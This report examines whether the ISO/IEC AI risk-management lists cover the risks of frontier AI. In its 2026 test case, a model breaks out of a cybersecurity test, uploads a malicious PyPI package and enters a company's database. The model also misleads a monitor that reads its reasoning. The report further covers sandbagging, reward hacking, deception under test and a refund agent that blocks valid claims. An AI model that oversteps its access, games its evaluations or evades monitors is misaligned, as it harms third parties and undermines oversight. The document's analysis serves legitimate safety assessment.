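The list does not show how much each cause matters, so staff trace the wrong payments. They find that 100 followed a missing tracking record, 50 were for purchases outside the new 30-day return period, and the other 50 had various causes. As a control, the retailer adds a short conventional program that blocks any payment in the first two groups. This leaves 50 wrong payments, or 0.5% of requests, and a loss of 2,000 euros.

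The retailer still has to test the control on a large enough random sample to check that it works. If 5 of 1,000 sampled requests led to wrong payments, the retailer could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1.05%, which is within the limit. One wrong payment in a sample of 200 would not rule out a rate above 1.25%.

The retailer should also check for reward hacking, which is not among the seven sources. If its developers had trained the agent to earn high customer ratings, the agent might have learned to pay doubtful claims because customers give higher ratings when they are paid, and cleaning the training data would not correct this.

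The 5,000-euro criterion counts only wrong payments, so an agent that refused every request would meet it. Suppose 150 valid requests a month also lack a tracking record, most of them from villages served by a small carrier that keeps none. The new control blocks them all, and these customers lose 6,000 euros. The retailer still loses 2,000 euros, so the total loss is 8,000 euros, the same as before. The retailer's risk register records the control as a success, although it has shifted most of the loss to customers.

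The retailer needs a separate criterion for unfair refusals, such as wrongly refusing at most 1% of valid requests in any delivery area. A single limit on the combined loss would let the retailer offset its customers' losses against its own savings, and it would not show how many of the refused requests came from a few villages. To apply the new criterion, staff would have to review a sample of refusals as well as payments.

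To meet both criteria, the retailer could send the 250 requests without a tracking record to a clerk. At six minutes each, they would take 25 hours a month. But if the clerk were rushed and approved them all, the retailer would again make 100 wrong payments, and its loss would rise to 6,000 euros, back over the limit.

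## How well the lists cover the risks of advanced AI

According to Ziosi and colleagues, both standards mainly address narrow AI systems, which do particular tasks, and SC 42 largely wrote them before general-purpose AI emerged. The retailer's refund agent has one job, whereas a large language model can do thousands, and its developer may not know all of them. This gap in the standards matters most for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

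### Objectives and risk sources without a fixed purpose

The lender knew what its model was for before building it, so it could set objectives before looking for risks. This order is harder for the developer of a general-purpose model because, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, sensible objectives depend partly on what the developer learns in later steps. For example, a developer may discover only after training that its model can find security flaws in other companies' software, and so have no reason to set an objective about it until then. ISO/IEC 42001 allows for this by requiring organizations to update their objectives "as appropriate", but it does not specify when a developer knows enough to set them.

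Developers of such models also write detailed specifications of how a model should behave, which raises the question of whose values the model should follow. The eleven objectives do not include making a system do what its developers or users intend.

The paper lists several risk sources that frontier AI adds to those in Annex B of ISO/IEC 23894, including a model's capabilities (what it can do), its propensities (what it tends to do) and its affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do, such as use the internet). The seven ISO sources mostly concern the conditions in which people build and run a system. Frontier companies' safety frameworks concentrate instead on capabilities and some propensities, and pay less attention to affordances and the context of deployment. Frontier developers could therefore learn something from the ISO list, even though it omits much of what worries them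 most.

### Eight risks compared with the lists

The table below shows how well the listed objectives and risk sources cover eight risks of advanced AI. "Named" means that an entry mentions the risk. "Broad reading" means that an entry's wording can include the risk, although its explanation or examples concern something else. "Absent" means that the risk is hard to find in any entry, even on a generous reading.

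| Risk | Coverage | Closest entry |
|---|---|---|
| Help with biological or cyber attacks | Broad reading | System life cycle (inappropriate usage, reuse) |
| Unintended goals or cheating on grading | Broad reading | System life cycle (flaws in design); machine learning |
| Deception and behaving differently under test | Absent | Lack of transparency and explainability |
| Unforeseen capabilities | Broad reading | Technology readiness |
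| Interacting agents | Broad reading | Complexity of environment |
| Harm from models used inside a lab before release | Broad reading | System life cycle; level of automation |
| Release of model weights | Broad reading | Excessive transparency; reuse |
| Society-wide effects | Absent, except for environmental impact | Environmental impact; fairness |

Some of these judgements are debatable, but no entry names any of the eight risks in full. Several of the broad readings also fit the text poorly. Annex B's example of reuse is a face recognition system that performs too badly for its new purpose, whereas the danger of a model that helps someone make a biological weapon comes from its ability to do so. The Bureau of Indian Standards text of Annex C mentions unknown "system limitations" under technology readiness, but not unknown abilities.

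The entry on excessive transparency might cover part of the risk of releasing a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, but it concerns what outsiders find out. Someone who downloads the weights can also run the model, retrain it to remove its safeguards, and keep it even if the developer later decides to withdraw it.

The clearest gap is deception. Annex B recommends explanations as an aid to testing, but it does not mention that a system might behave well because it has recognized that it is being tested.

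The impact assessment in clause 6.1.4 helps with two rows of the table because it must cover foreseeable misuse and effects on societies. How much it helps depends on what an organization can foresee. Ziosi and colleagues describe methods for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly for frontier systems, whose abilities vary with the prompt and with the tools and other software connected to them.

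### Lists made for general-purpose AI

The AI Standards Lab, a group that drafts text for use in standards, made an early attempt to fill these gaps. Its catalogue, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024), uses almost the same definition of a risk source as ISO 31000, but defines risk in terms of harm, as ISO/IEC Guide 51 does. The catalogue has entries on goal-directedness, deception, situational awareness and self-proliferation (a system's ability to copy itself to other computers).

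The ISO objective of robustness can miss goal misgeneralization, one of the entries in the catalogue. In the catalogue's example, a chatbot schedules meetings for a user who always chooses restaurants. When the pandemic begins, the user asks for an online meeting, and the chatbot tries to persuade the user that the restaurant is safe. It is still good at scheduling and persuading, but it has learned the wrong goal. A robustness target based on the number of meetings booked might not reveal the problem.

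The catalogue also includes strategic underperformance, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities and so appears safe to release. Given this risk, an assessor should not assume that a model is harmless just because it failed every question about making weapons.

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts ISO/IEC 23894 and a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its factors for severe harm include high-impact misuse, harmful deception and loss of control. It also recommends that developers track important risks that nobody can yet measure.

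Two of their other factors are correlated bias and correlated failures, which arise when many organizations depend on the same model. Suppose five employers each use a different screening system that wrongly rejects 10% of suitable applicants. If the errors are independent, a suitable applicant has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being rejected by all five. If all five employers use one model that always gives the same applicant the same result, the chance is 1 in 10. Each employer would find a 10% error rate in both cases, so it could not detect the difference by assessing only its own system.

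A third list is in the European Union's code for providers of general-purpose AI models, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Its Appendix 1.3 has 37 potential sources of systemic risk under three headings:

| Heading | Number of entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Model capabilities | 14 | Offensive cyber capabilities; evading human oversight; automating AI research |
| Model propensities | 10 | Misalignment with human intent; "colluding" with other AI models |
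| Model affordances and other systemic risk sources | 13 | Access to tools; release and distribution strategies; number of users |

The third heading overlaps with the ISO list. It includes the level of human oversight, a lack of explainability, and uses that do not match what a model can do. The first two headings have few counterparts in the ISO list. But the Code's list lacks entries for defective hardware, poor training data and decommissioning, so it could not replace the ISO list even for a frontier developer.

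The Code covers most of the eight risks in the earlier table, and one entry mentions a model's ability to detect that it is being evaluated. The Code has no separate entry for unforeseen capabilities, which are hard to list, or for use inside a lab before release, though it defines "use" to include use by the developer.

The Code describes its list as non-exhaustive too, but developers who sign it have less freedom than users of Annex C. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

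### A test case from 2026

In September 2026, the AI developer Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had entered real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test gave a model a fictional scenario and a secret to retrieve from a target machine. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and fifteen outside systems installed it. One leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model mostly described its surroundings as a simulation.

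Anthropic tested how seriously to take that reasoning. Researchers showed the results of the model's actions one at a time to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized such evidence about 1% of the time. The researchers also edited the record and re-ran the model from just before it committed to the upload. With stronger signs of a real internet, it acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it acted outside its test environment in about 45% of runs, the same as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using the original route.

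Three of the ISO risk sources fit parts of this case. The misconfiguration is an example of inadequate deployment, which Annex C mentions. (Annex B covers shortages of memory or network capacity, but here the model had too much network access.) The level of automation fits because the models worked for 10 to 34 hours without human intervention. Complexity of environment fits because Anthropic had never tested an exercise that both mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within its permitted scope.

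An assessor who followed up on these entries might have prevented all four incidents. Anthropic believes they would not have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated, and an assessor can check a network connection without understanding how models reason.

But no entry prompts an assessor to examine how readily a model discounts evidence that its surroundings are real. An organization that only repaired the connection would use the same model in its next project. In later simulations of ordinary software and data work, Mythos 5 tried to leave its test environment in 59% of runs.

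The transparency entry could even have misled an assessor. It encourages people to find out why a system acts as it does, and the easiest way is to read the model's reasoning. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems read Mythos 5's reasoning and flagged only about 1% of its actions, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. TR 5469's warning about coherent but wrong explanations addresses this problem more closely than anything in Annex B.

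The machine learning entry would probably not have helped either, because it is mostly about data. Anthropic found no single root cause, but it now thinks one of its decisions about what to reward during training was a mistake. It had left out impossible exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure, partly because it suspected that these exercises made the model lazy.

The newer lists cover this behaviour better, but still incompletely. The EU Code's entry on misalignment with human intent would at least have directed attention to the model's behaviour. The entries on situational awareness in Gipiškis and colleagues mainly concern a model that recognizes a test and behaves better because of it, whereas Mythos 5 apparently mistook the real world for a test and behaved worse. Knowing the general category of risk was also not enough. Anthropic had already reported milder forms of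 biased reasoning and recklessness in its models, yet its checks before release gave no warning of behaviour this serious.

### Whether broad entries are enough

SC 42 can reasonably defend the lists because Annex C is openly incomplete and organizations are supposed to determine for themselves what is relevant. The introduction to the CEN/CLC text describes the objectives and risk sources in ISO/IEC 23894 as "common". Most organizations that use the standards are more like the lender than Anthropic, and would waste time on an entry about self-proliferation.

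Broad entries also go out of date slowly. The entries on complexity of environment and level of automation still apply to agents that work alone for a day, which hardly existed when SC 42 wrote the lists. More specific lists need frequent revision. Barrett and colleagues published their first version in 2023, and by January 2025 they had expanded its treatment of deliberate underperformance on tests and situational awareness. A committee that needs many national bodies to agree would find it difficult to revise its lists at that pace. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) includes both ISO standards among the documents that could be useful for frontier AI.

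However, some entries stay current mainly because they are vague. "Flaws in design" will never go out of date because it covers every mistake a designer can make. Gipiškis and colleagues explain that a checklist is meant to reduce the chance of overlooking a risk. By that standard, an entry is useful only if it leads people to look for risks they would otherwise miss. An assessor can file reward hacking under "flaws in design" only if they already know about it.

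In July 2026, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, but by September it had concluded that the models' behaviour was misaligned. The July explanation fits easily into the list of seven risk sources, under deployment and environment, but the September explanation has no obvious place there. An assessor who used the list to check the July explanation could have matched every cause to an entry and seen no reason to investigate further.

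A longer list would not solve this by itself. Ziosi and colleagues cite a warning that risk classifications take a long time to develop and can give a misleading sense of completeness. Campos and colleagues therefore recommend that developers first go through the known risks in the literature. Developers may exclude a risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and they must document the reason. Testers inside and outside the company should then search for new dangers without being limited to predefined categories.

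The second step can reveal risks that nobody thought to list. In the paper's example, a model that can read very long documents may acquire dangerous knowledge about biological weapons while someone is using it. Developers might miss this risk if they assume that a model can help with such weapons only through what it learned in training.

The rule on exclusions, which Annex C lacks, is probably the more important difference. SC 42 could keep its seven broad sources, require organizations to justify leaving any out, and refer developers of general-purpose models to a more specific list that is easier to update. Much of the text already exists in the catalogue by Gipiškis and colleagues, who placed it in the public domain so that standards committees could copy it.

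### What a certificate shows about a frontier developer

Anthropic (2025) announced in January that Schellman Compliance, an accredited certification body, had certified its AI management system under ISO/IEC 42001. The company described itself as one of the first frontier labs to achieve this. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) also includes an entry for the standard.

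In its announcement, Anthropic calls the certificate independent validation of a framework to "identify, assess and mitigate potential risks", and highlights policies, testing and monitoring, transparency, and defined responsibilities. Anthropic says the certification builds on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for the risks of increasingly capable models. The certification does not necessarily mean that the auditors judged whether that policy's safeguards were strict enough.

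The incidents came later, one of them in January 2026. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a process for assessing risks but does not guarantee that the process will find them all, so the incidents do not show that Anthropic failed to conform to it. Some of Anthropic's responses were those a management system should produce. It notified the affected parties, added tests for the behaviour it had missed, and set requirements for outside partners that test unreleased models.

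The certificate is therefore some evidence that a developer has people and procedures for dealing with such failures. It is very weak evidence about how a particular model will behave, and a customer cannot learn from it whether the developer ever considered deception or biased reasoning as a risk. The developer also sets the scope of its own management system, so a customer would need to check whether the certified scope includes testing before release, because these incidents happened during that testing.
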